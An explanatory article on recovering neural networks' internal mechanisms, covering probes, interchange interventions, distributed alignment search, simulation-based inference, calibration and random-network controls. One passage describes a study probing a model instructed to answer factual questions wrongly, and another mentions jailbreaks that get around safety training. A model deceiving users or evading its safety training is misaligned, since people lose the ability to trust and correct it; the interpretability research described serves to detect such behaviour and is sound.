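# Causal and simulation-based methods for recovering internal mechanisms of neural networks

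## Inferring a mechanism from activations

Causal and simulation-based methods use recordings of a neural network's activations to try to infer how it gets its answers. There are two main branches. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, change part of the network's internal state, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In simulation-based inference and related methods, they generate examples whose mechanism they already know and train a second model to infer the mechanism from the recordings.

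A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. A unit's activation is the number it outputs on a given input, and a layer's activations together form a vector called its hidden state. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a recursion in which a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each later layer, and the last vector is the output. Training sets the weights, and after that only the activations change from one input to the next.

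Researchers trying to recover a network's mechanism may be looking for different things. Some want latent features, which are properties of the input that the network supposedly represents, often as directions in activation space. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of a suitable representation as a feature, and require separate evidence for what it means. Others want causal variables, which belong to a high-level algorithm written as a small causal model with named variables and rules linking them. The claim is that the network stores each variable somewhere and computes with it. Still others can observe a network running but don't have its parameters, and want to recover the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) sets up the reverse case, in which a language model gets another network's weights as text but cannot run it.

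### An inverse problem with nothing hidden

Computing activations from weights and an input is a forward problem, since it runs from causes to effects. An inverse problem runs from effects to causes, as when a CT scanner turns X-ray measurements into a picture of tissue. The scanner is needed because the tissue can't be observed directly, whereas the inside of a neural network can. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) had similarly argued that causal inference on a network avoids the field's usual problem of unobserved causes, because the network is a closed and controlled system.

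In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) grant that the weights and elementary operations completely describe a network, but observe that nobody they know feels they grasp how the processing works. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a policy of three rules is enough never to lose. Nobody knows such a short list for Go, and a network that plays it well may not have one either. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) offers a slightly more hopeful view, that some description shorter than the full list of weights and activity values ought to exist, although nothing guarantees that people will find it satisfying. In this inverse problem, researchers have all the weights and activity values and must infer the description that accounts for them.

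### Present and used

A network small enough to check by hand shows how easily such a description goes wrong. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and it omits the nonlinear step to keep the arithmetic visible:

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

output = h1 + h2 = 2·x1

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | (h1 − h2)/2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 | 5 | 6 |
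| 7 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 14 |

A probe is a second model, usually a simple one, that learns to predict some property of the input from the activations. Here a linear probe can recover x2 exactly, because (h1 − h2)/2 equals x2 on every input. The network therefore represents x2 in one sense, but probe accuracy doesn't show whether the output uses x2, and here it does not. In the first two rows, x2 goes from 1 to 5 and both hidden units change, but the output stays at 6, as it would for any x2. The hidden units carry x2 with opposite signs, so it cancels when the last layer adds them.

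This problem extends beyond toy arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to form hypotheses and interventions to confirm them. Accuracy also depends on the probe as well as the activations, because a powerful enough probe can compute a property that the network never computed. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the field does not agree on a remedy.

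An intervention sets part of the hidden state to a chosen value and runs the rest of the network from there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the common choices as zero, the average over a dataset, and the value from a different input. The last of these is called an interchange intervention. In the toy network, the input (3, 1) gives the hidden state (4, 2) and the output 6, while the input (7, 2) gives the hidden state (9, 5). An interchange intervention on the first run replaces parts of (4, 2) with parts of (9, 5).

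Replacing h1 alone gives the hidden state (9, 2) and an output of 11. This shows that h1 affects the output, but 11 is not the correct answer for either input, and if h1 alone stored x1, the output would have been 14. The same hidden state can also be described by u = (h1 + h2)/2 and v = (h1 − h2)/2, which equal x1 and x2. Replacing v gives the hidden state (5, 1) and leaves the output at 6. Replacing u gives (8, 6) and an output of 14, as the rule "double x1" predicts. The change from (h1, h2) to (u, v) is an alignment map, an invertible function that gives each causal variable its own coordinates. In a real network, these coordinates are unknown beforehand, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them by gradient descent.

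Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. For example, the output of 11 shows that h1 is relevant but not what h1 does. They also cite a cautionary example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover, because the sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further downstream. Similarly, when researchers remove a component from an artificial network, later components partly compensate. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on both the component and the response of everything after it.

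Refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request, is the clearest example of how much each kind of evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues place it on the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at that layer affects refusal under the conditions of the test. The same intervention could still fail on a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training. The top rung concerns a single case in which the model complied with a prompt, and asks what change to its activations would have made it refuse.

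In large models, the features that a probe detects can overlap only partly with those the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, while instructing the model to answer factual questions wrongly. They split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The tops of the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and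 removing random features flipped 1%.

The contrast is somewhat smaller than the 27% suggests. When the features were ranked on half of the statements and removed on the other half, the figures were 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Removing probe-only features still had a much larger effect than removing random ones, so it would be too strong to call them unused. These results also come from only one probe on one model.

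### Several descriptions of one network

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions determine it uniquely, or up to a stated equivalence. In the toy network, hidden units of the form h1 = x1 + k·x2 and h2 = x1 − k·x2 produce the output 2·x1 for every value of k, so the weight k cannot be identified from inputs and outputs alone. It can be calculated from the hidden state on any single input where x2 is not zero.

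Full access helps less with identifying the algorithm. "Double x1" passes every interchange test on the coordinate u. An algorithm that first forms x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 and then adds them also passes every test, and it even predicts the 11. So does an algorithm that forms x1 + 3·x2 and x1 − 3·x2, if its variables may lie along the directions 2·h1 − h2 and 2·h2 − h1. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, but the interventions don't distinguish them. Choosing between them requires a criterion besides the data, perhaps a preference for single units or for fewer variables. The toy network may be an unusually convenient example, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites exhaustive searches of small networks that also found many incompatible explanations.

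Whether a method has recovered the latent features depends largely on how much two sets of recovered features can differ and still count as the same. The strong definition in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) lets them differ only in order, scale and offset, while the weak one lets each set be a linear mixture of the other. The hidden units of the toy network are a linear mixture of x1 and x2, so reading them off would recover the inputs only in the weak sense.

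Zhou (2026, *Complete or Sparse*) proves that in supervised learning, the best encoders are linear in the true latent variables when the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are variables. Even then, recovering individual variables rather than mixtures requires further constraints. With fewer dimensions, recovery generically fails. Large networks may well have this problem, since on the superposition hypothesis they represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. SAEs address this by assuming that only a few features are active at once. That assumption may be reasonable, but Joshi and colleagues caution that interpretable SAE features are not necessarily unique or identifiable.

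### Priors, posteriors and simulators

Where the evidence leaves several answers open, one can at least assign them probabilities. The prior is the distribution over the unknown quantity before seeing the data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

p(θ | x) = p(θ) · p(x | θ) / p(x)

Here θ is the unknown parameter, x is the data, and the likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability of the data if θ were the true value. For many systems, nobody can write a usable formula for the likelihood, but people can often write a simulator, a program that generates data from chosen parameter values.

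*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a thrown ball. A program draws an angle between 0 and 90 degrees from a prior, simulates the throw with a random tailwind and some measurement error, and records the distance. It does this 1,000 times. If a real ball lands at 13 metres, the posterior over angles has two peaks, because both low and high throws can reach that distance while throws at intermediate angles go too far. A single best guess would hide the second peak. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) trains a network on the simulated pairs of angle and distance to output the whole posterior for any new distance.

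*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) gives the general reason for using probabilities here: the forward model often cannot be inverted uniquely, because of noise or because different parameters have the same effect. The toy network has the second problem, since its outputs do not depend on k. If a simulator draws k from a prior, builds the network and records only its outputs, the posterior for k equals the prior, however many outputs are collected. If the simulator also records a hidden unit, with a little noise, the posterior concentrates around the true k.

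All of this assumes that the simulator resembles the system it stands in for. If no parameter setting produces data like the real recordings, the simulator is misspecified, which Deistler and colleagues warn can severely affect the results.

### Accuracy and calibration

Suppose that a decoder gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%, and 60 of them are right. Its accuracy is 60%. Its calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right, is off by 20 percentage points. Had it stated 60% each time, its calibration would have been perfect and its accuracy no better. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition as a formula:

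P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found that a more accurate network can be less well calibrated. On a standard set of images, a network with 110 layers classified more accurately than one with 5, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The smaller network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

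More recently, language models have shown the same problem. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. The gap depended on difficulty. When models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. On easy tests, the models were mostly underconfident.

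Good calibration can also be uninformative. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model will look calibrated if it states its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. That confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. A decoder that always returns the prior for k has much the same problem. For posteriors over continuous quantities, the usual calibration check is coverage, the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. Over many cases, about 90% of a method's 90% intervals should contain the true value.

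### Where the evidence comes from

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways that an inference from activations to a mechanism can fail. The estimate may vary with the random seed or the dataset, the best available explanation may fit badly, or incompatible explanations may fit equally well. The measured quantity may also not be the one the claim is about, as when someone treats decodability as proof of computation.

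Interventions test most directly whether the network depends on what a probe has found. Controls apply the same analysis to a system that cannot contain the mechanism, typically the same architecture with random weights. In the toy network, for example, a linear probe would recover x2 perfectly with almost any random choice of the four input weights, so a perfect score is not evidence that the network has learned anything. Proofs and enumeration address whether an explanation is unique. A proof can cover a whole class of networks, while enumeration lists every explanation that fits one small network.

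Other studies build a network or dataset around a known mechanism and check whether the method finds it. This leaves open how far success carries over to networks that nobody designed. Repeated measurement means rerunning an analysis with other seeds, data or settings to see whether its conclusion holds. Simulation with coverage checks tests whether a method's stated uncertainty is accurate. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the tester draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, runs the inference, and repeats this many times. A method that passes works on data the simulator could plausibly have produced, but real recordings may not resemble such data.

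## Intervention experiments on trained networks

To test whether a trained network implements a high-level algorithm, a researcher first chooses a location in the network that might represent each causal variable in the algorithm. The researcher then swaps the activations at that location between many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

### The equality task

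Psychologists test relational reasoning with the hierarchical equality task, which presents four objects and asks whether the two pairs stand in the same relation:

(x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4)

The answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and False otherwise. The natural algorithm compares the two objects in the left pair, does the same for the right pair, and then compares the two results, so it has two intermediate variables, the left relation and the right relation. A network can get every answer right without using this algorithm, for example by carrying all four objects to the last layer and comparing them only there.

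In the base input (A, A, B, C), the left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so the output is False. We then run the network on a source input whose left pair is unequal, and copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the left relation into the base run. If that part does hold the left relation, the base run should continue as though its left pair were unequal. The right pair is unequal too, so the output should change to True, even though the base input is unchanged.

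Some source inputs test this much better than others:

| Source input | Left pair of the source | Correct output on the source | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (D, D, E, F) | equal | False | False |
| (D, E, F, G) | unequal | True | True |
| (D, E, F, F) | unequal | False | True |

With (D, D, E, F), the algorithm predicts no change, so the network passes even if the swapped part has no influence on anything. With (D, E, F, G), the prediction is True, but so is the source's own answer, so the network would also pass if the swapped part held the finished answer. With (D, E, F, F), the prediction is True although base and source each give False on their own, so the network can't pass by keeping the base's answer or copying the source's.

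Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. If the researcher draws inputs at random and half of all left pairs are equal, the algorithm predicts no change for half of the swaps. Swaps that have no effect on the network's output therefore score 50%, which is the chance level for this task.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) were the first to test this task with learned alignments, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They trained a three-layer network, with random vectors as objects, until it answered perfectly even for objects that weren't in its training data. Then they looked for the two relations in blocks of neighbouring units. The best blocks reached an IIA of only 60%. The network may not compute the relations at all, or it may compute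 them in a form that doesn't line up with single units.

### Learning where the variables sit

Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles the second possibility by learning new axes for the hidden state. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable, then draws a base input and a source input. The algorithm computes the output that should follow the swap, and this output becomes the training label.
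2. The network runs on both inputs, giving the hidden states h_base and h_source.
3. An orthogonal matrix R re-expresses both states along new axes. Such a matrix can rotate or reflect a vector but cannot stretch it.
4. The first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base.
5. The inverse of R turns the mixed vector back into an ordinary hidden state, and the rest of the network runs from there.
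6. A cross-entropy loss penalises the network for giving the label a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss, while the network's own weights stay frozen.
7. After training, the researcher fixes R and measures IIA on pairs of inputs that played no part in training.

If P is the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I is the identity matrix, steps 3 to 5 come to one formula:

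h_new = R⁻¹ [ (I − P) R h_base + P R h_source ]

In the toy network that outputs 2·x1, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the hidden states (4, 2) and (9, 5) into roughly (4.24, −1.41) and (9.90, −2.83). Replacing the first state's first coordinate with the second's gives (9.90, −1.41), which rotates back to (8, 6), the same state as replacing u gave. A person could work out the angle by hand in this example, but DAS has to find the rotation using only the swaps.

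In the first layer of the equality network, DAS aligned the two relations with an IIA of 100%, using eight of the layer's 16 dimensions for each variable. Even one dimension per variable gave 88%. In the third layer, IIA fell to 50%, probably because the network had by then merged the two relations into an answer. An alternative algorithm, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, reached at most 55% in any layer.

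Geiger and colleagues report these scores on the training pairs and for the best of three random seeds, which inflates them slightly. A 16-by-16 matrix can memorise little of the 640,000 training pairs, though, so scores on new pairs are probably only slightly lower. DAS took a little over eight minutes, whereas trying every choice of 16 units out of 32 would take 19 years, at roughly a second for each of about 600 million alignments.

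Even a perfect IIA can mislead about what the network has stored. In a second experiment, the same researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses such relations. Swapping the relation between the two words gave an IIA of 100% at layer 9. But when the researchers ran DAS again inside the subspace they had found, that subspace split almost perfectly (97% to 98%) into parts for the identities of the words. The network seemed to store the two words, from which the relation follows, and perhaps had not yet computed the relation itself. The same check on the equality network found no trace of the first object in the subspace for the left relation (51%), so that network does seem to have computed the relation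 and discarded the objects.

DAS uses an orthogonal matrix, which can only pick out linear subspaces, so it may miss a variable that the network encodes along a curve. Non-linear alignment maps would find such a variable, but they introduce problems that only control experiments reveal. The researcher must choose the layer and subspace size beforehand, and must also propose the right algorithm, because DAS only searches for where the network encodes an algorithm's variables. The training pairs also have to include enough cases like (D, E, F, F). Training only on pairs like (D, E, F, G) would reward a rotation that just finds the final answer.

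### Learning the size of the subspace

For a hidden state with 1,024 dimensions, plain DAS would in principle need a separate run for every subspace size from 1 to 1,024. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced, learns the size along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the swap takes that share of its value from the source and the rest from the base. For a variable that occupies the coordinates between two boundaries, b1 and b2, the weight of coordinate i is

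m_i = sigmoid((i − b1) / β) · sigmoid((b2 − i) / β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weight is close to 1 well inside the boundaries and close to 0 well outside them. Gradient descent can move the boundaries because the edges are soft. During training, β shrinks from 50 to 0.1, which sharpens the edges. For the final test, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

The researchers applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model released in 2023. Alpaca is a transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a hidden state for every token at every layer. The prompts gave a price range and an amount, and told the model to answer yes only if the amount lay within the range. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly. The researchers trained a separate alignment for each of four algorithms that would solve the task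 perfectly, using 20,000 examples per run, in 7 of the 32 layers.

| Intermediate variable in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Both checks, above the lower and below the upper bound | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The whole range as one variable | 72% | about 60% |

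The highest IIA here is the maximum over layers, token positions and three random seeds. The algorithms never make mistakes but Alpaca does, so its accuracy of 85% is a rough ceiling on IIA. A swap can exceed this ceiling if it happens to leave the model in a better state than before. The two boundary algorithms reach the ceiling. The other two fall well short but still cover 40% to 48% of the distance from the random rotation's IIA to the ceiling. If the researchers had thought of only those two, either might have looked like a promising first approximation.

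Wu and colleagues then tested the learned rotations on prompts outside the training set. A rotation trained on prices from $5.49 to $8.49 worked just as well on prices from $2.51 to $5.51, with an IIA of 95%. IIA was 83% when the prompts began with irrelevant sentences written by GPT-4, such as "Beans in my boots?" It was also 83% when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no, and there the alignment failed only in the top layers at the final token, where the model selects its output word. These transfer results are better evidence than the headline scores because the rotations were not trained on the new prompts.

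In the alignments Boundless DAS found, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the hidden state. When it found no alignment, Wu and colleagues did not conclude that the variable was absent, because the network may encode it non-linearly or the right algorithm may not be among the candidates. They also had trouble finding tasks to study, because open models of the time failed most puzzles that needed an intermediate step.

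### Patching, mediation and scrubbing

Many other techniques also overwrite part of a hidden state. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) unifies activation patching, causal mediation analysis, causal scrubbing, DAS and other methods under a single theory. The methods differ mainly in which value they insert and which prediction they check, and therefore in what a positive result shows. The equality network can illustrate each method.

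Activation patching is another name for the interchange intervention, though people often use it without hypothesizing an algorithm that the network implements. They copy the state of a unit, a layer or a token position from one run into another and check whether the output changes. If copying one unit from a run on (D, E, F, F) changes the base output from False to True, that unit is causally relevant for this pair of inputs, but the result doesn't show what role it plays. A hypothesized algorithm predicts the output for every pair of inputs, and testing many of these predictions can narrow down which variable the unit represents.

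Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen component. For example, changing the input from (A, A, B, C) to (A, D, B, C) changes the answer from False to True. To measure the indirect effect, one keeps the original input but sets the component to the state it would have on the changed input. To measure the direct effect, one changes the input but holds the component at its original state. If the first manipulation flips the answer and the second doesn't, the component carries the whole effect of this change. It might do so because it represents the left relation, the identity of the second object or the finished answer, and mediation analysis doesn't distinguish among these possibilities.

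Causal scrubbing tests whether a network's behaviour survives replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is correct. If a subspace holds only the left relation, then its state on (A, A, B, C) should be interchangeable with its state on any other input whose left pair is equal. The researcher makes such replacements throughout the network, replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with states from random inputs, and measures how well the network still does the task. A large drop in performance means that the hypothesis omits something the network uses. If performance holds up, the hypothesis includes enough to explain the behaviour on those inputs, though it may also include distinctions that the network never makes. Scrubbing mostly tests whether behaviour stays the same under these replacements, whereas an informative interchange intervention tests whether the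 output changes in the predicted way.

### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" They found that it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February. Earlier studies had found that language models arrange the months in a circle inside their activations, which suggested that the model might instead start at August and rotate by six steps.

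They ran DAS separately on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on plain additions such as "6+8=". Each run used 3,584 pairs of correctly answered prompts for training and 512 for testing, and looked for three variables at the last token: the starting point (August), the offset (six) and the result. All four tasks pointed to layer 18, and within it to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that transforms each token's state separately. These are the test IIAs on either side of that MLP:

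| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In the months task, the IIA of the starting point drops by about 80 points after the MLP, as expected if the MLP combines the two inputs. But the scores so far would fit an algorithm that rotates around a circle of months equally well, because both algorithms have a starting point, an offset and a result, and differ in whether they compute an intermediate sum.

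To separate them, Feucht and colleagues swapped states between tasks. If the model computes 14 on the way to February, then moving its state from the August question into an arbitrary addition prompt should make it print 14. This worked in over 60% of trials, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as successes, and the model never printed a month. Three months and fifteen months both lead to March, but the model printed different numbers for them after the swap, so at layer 18 it had not yet dropped the extra year. In the other direction, moving the state from "6+8=" into a question about months tends to produce February. Across the three cyclic tasks, this kind of swap gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months it was about as accurate as the model without intervention. DAS had trained on each task separately, so it could not have fit these cross-task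 swaps.

The swaps also explain some of the model's mistakes. Llama often fails when the answer runs past December, as when it is asked which month is twenty months after October. When the researchers moved the states from month prompts it had answered wrongly into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. It had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June.

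Probes find the circle of months at the token that names the starting month. At the last token, where the addition happens, they find no reliable circle of months until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum has appeared. Layer 18 also has circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than months. For example, 4 and 14 fall on the same point of the circle with period 10, and the circle with period 2 only separates odd from even. Probes that learned these circles from plain addition could also steer the answers to questions about months, but this required amplifying the signal tenfold, which suggests that these features are only part of what the later layers use.

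Accuracy on plain addition depends heavily on 28 units, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other units in that MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86%.

The weekday results are less consistent. When the researchers moved sums from weekday questions into additions, the sums came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the weekdays. They also didn't study how the model converts a sum into a month, and they make no claim about other models.

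### When the score is neither chance nor 100%

An IIA means little without its chance level and the network's own accuracy. The inputs to plain addition in Llama had an IIA of about 62%. A poor hypothesis about a yes-or-no question might score the same, since a swap that does nothing can score 50% on such a task. In the addition task, where the first number can be anything from 1 to 100, a useless swap of that number would succeed about 1% of the time. The network's accuracy sets a rough ceiling on IIA unless the algorithm also predicts the network's errors. Both of the 2026 studies described here mostly avoid this ceiling by training and testing on prompts that the model answers correctly.

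Even with both reference points, the same average can have different explanations. Suppose that the IIA is 75% and chance is 50%. The algorithm might describe the network perfectly on 71% of inputs and not at all on the rest. A swap involves two inputs, so both would come from that 71% about half the time (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The remaining swaps would succeed by chance half the time, which brings the total to 75%. Alternatively, the algorithm might hold for every input, but with a slightly misplaced subspace that spoils a quarter of the swaps at random. Or the chosen place might hold a different variable that usually leads to the same output. An IIA of 75% therefore doesn't mean that the network runs the algorithm three quarters of the time. The estimate also has sampling error, which can matter when the number of test pairs is small.

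Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, try to tell such cases apart by looking at individual pairs of inputs. They keep the inputs that the network answers correctly, find an alignment, and then swap between every two inputs in both directions. If both swaps succeed, they link the two inputs. They then search for large groups with at least 98% of the possible links. Finding the largest such group exactly is computationally infeasible, so they grow groups step by step from the ten best-connected inputs. To check that the groups aren't an accident of the sample, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

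Their first test has a known answer. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a logical formula of the form "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are comparisons between tokens and each is true half the time. They then deliberately proposed an algorithm that was too simple, with the final answer as its only variable. DAS found a place at layer 7 where this algorithm had an IIA of 78%. The grouping explained this score by separating inputs where "a and b" was false from those where it was true. In the first group, the answer is c, so a place that holds only c behaves as though it held the answer.

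A place that holds only c, the wrong variable, would score about 81%, close to the 78% found with DAS. In half of the trials, the source's c is true, so the swap makes the network output True, as the algorithm predicts. In the other half, the network outputs the base's value of "a and b", while the algorithm predicts the source's value. Since "a and b" is true for a quarter of inputs, the two agree 62.5% of the time, which brings the average over all trials to about 81%.

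Li and colleagues then added "a and b" to the algorithm as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated out "a" in turn. They conclude that the network computes "(a and b) or c" rather than "(a or c) and (b or c)", which gives the same answers through different steps. However, a high IIA within the group where "a and b" is true is not evidence for the algorithm. The final answer in that group is always True, so the predicted answer after any swap within it is also True, and the swap succeeds whatever the place contains.

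The method did better on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model that nobody had trained for the purpose. The model read ten sentences of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question such as who had filled the cup. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right sentence and then looks up the name. When the researchers swapped the whole hidden state of the final token at layer 15, only 24% of the pairs passed in both directions. The inputs that passed with one another were mostly those with a question about one of the first three sentences or the last, while the algorithm failed on the six in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking positions one at a time. A rule based on position alone picked out new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier using SAE features reached 98%. The successful group mixes four positions, so swaps within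 it often call for a changed answer, which is why the high score here supports the algorithm for that part of the input space.

Their last case shows that a high score within a group doesn't always indicate success. They looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language people speak in a city, using a version of DAS that also penalises changes to other facts, such as the country or continent. On new cities the IIA was 14.3%. The grouping then produced two clean groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But when two English-speaking cities are swapped, the expected answer is "English", which the model would have given anyway, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. Only swaps between languages test the hypothesis, and most of those failed. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the subspace separates a few large language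 groups and doesn't represent language in general.

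## Control experiments on random networks and misleading subspaces

An interchange intervention can succeed even when the swapped subspace does nothing, as with the English-speaking cities. A trained alignment map may also do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Running the method on a random network can expose this, because any mechanism it finds there must come from the method or the input data.

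### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise give about 50 false positives.

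*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a copy of BERT with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations. A probe on the same activations also predicted the sentiment with some accuracy. The random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but words like "awful" and "great" still produce different activations, which may be enough for the probe to predict sentiment.

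A probe score above chance doesn't show that training produced what the probe found. The same probe's score on a random network is a better baseline than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that with this baseline, some discoveries made with probes disappear and the effects in standard analyses shrink substantially.

SAEs have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers also give features that look interpretable. This may be because random weights can preserve differences between words, and a direction that responds to a single word would look meaningful to a person reading the examples that activate it. This doesn't mean that the SAE features of trained models are spurious. But if most features of a trained model are reported to be interpretable, we need the same count for a randomly initialised copy to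 tell how much of this is due to training.

As a control, researchers can randomise every weight, reinitialise a single block, apply a random rotation to a representation, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. The study of Alpaca used random rotations as its baseline, which shows how an untrained map scores on a trained network, but not how a trained map would score on an untrained network.

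### Alignment maps that do the computation

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ran that experiment with three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the hidden state as it is, and a greedy search assigns single units to each variable. The linear map is the orthogonal matrix from DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which splits the hidden state into two halves, a and b, and changes them in turn:

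a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G are small neural networks. However complicated they are, we can undo the step by subtracting G(a′) from b′ and then F(b) from a′. Stacking more of these layers gives a more powerful map that is still invertible.

Such a map can compute a variable that the network never computed. Suppose the hidden state of an untrained network holds only the two objects of the left pair and a spare number s, which is always 0. The map leaves the objects alone and adds 1 to s if they are equal, so s now looks like the coordinate for the left relation. If the source pair is equal and the base pair isn't, the swap puts a 1 into the base. The inverse map subtracts nothing because the base objects are unequal, so the later layers receive s = 1. If both pairs are equal, the inverse map subtracts the 1 and the later layers receive the original state. The state therefore changes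 exactly when the two relations differ, although the network never compared the objects. A more powerful map can also learn which change in the state produces the right output.

For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues used a three-layer network with 16 units per layer. After training, linear maps gave much the same pattern as the original DAS experiment, with a sharp drop in IIA in the third layer. Ten-layer non-linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA in all three network layers. However, the most complex maps also passed 80% IIA when trained on the untrained network, where chance is about 50%, so the high IIA in the third layer does not establish that it encodes the two relations along a curve.

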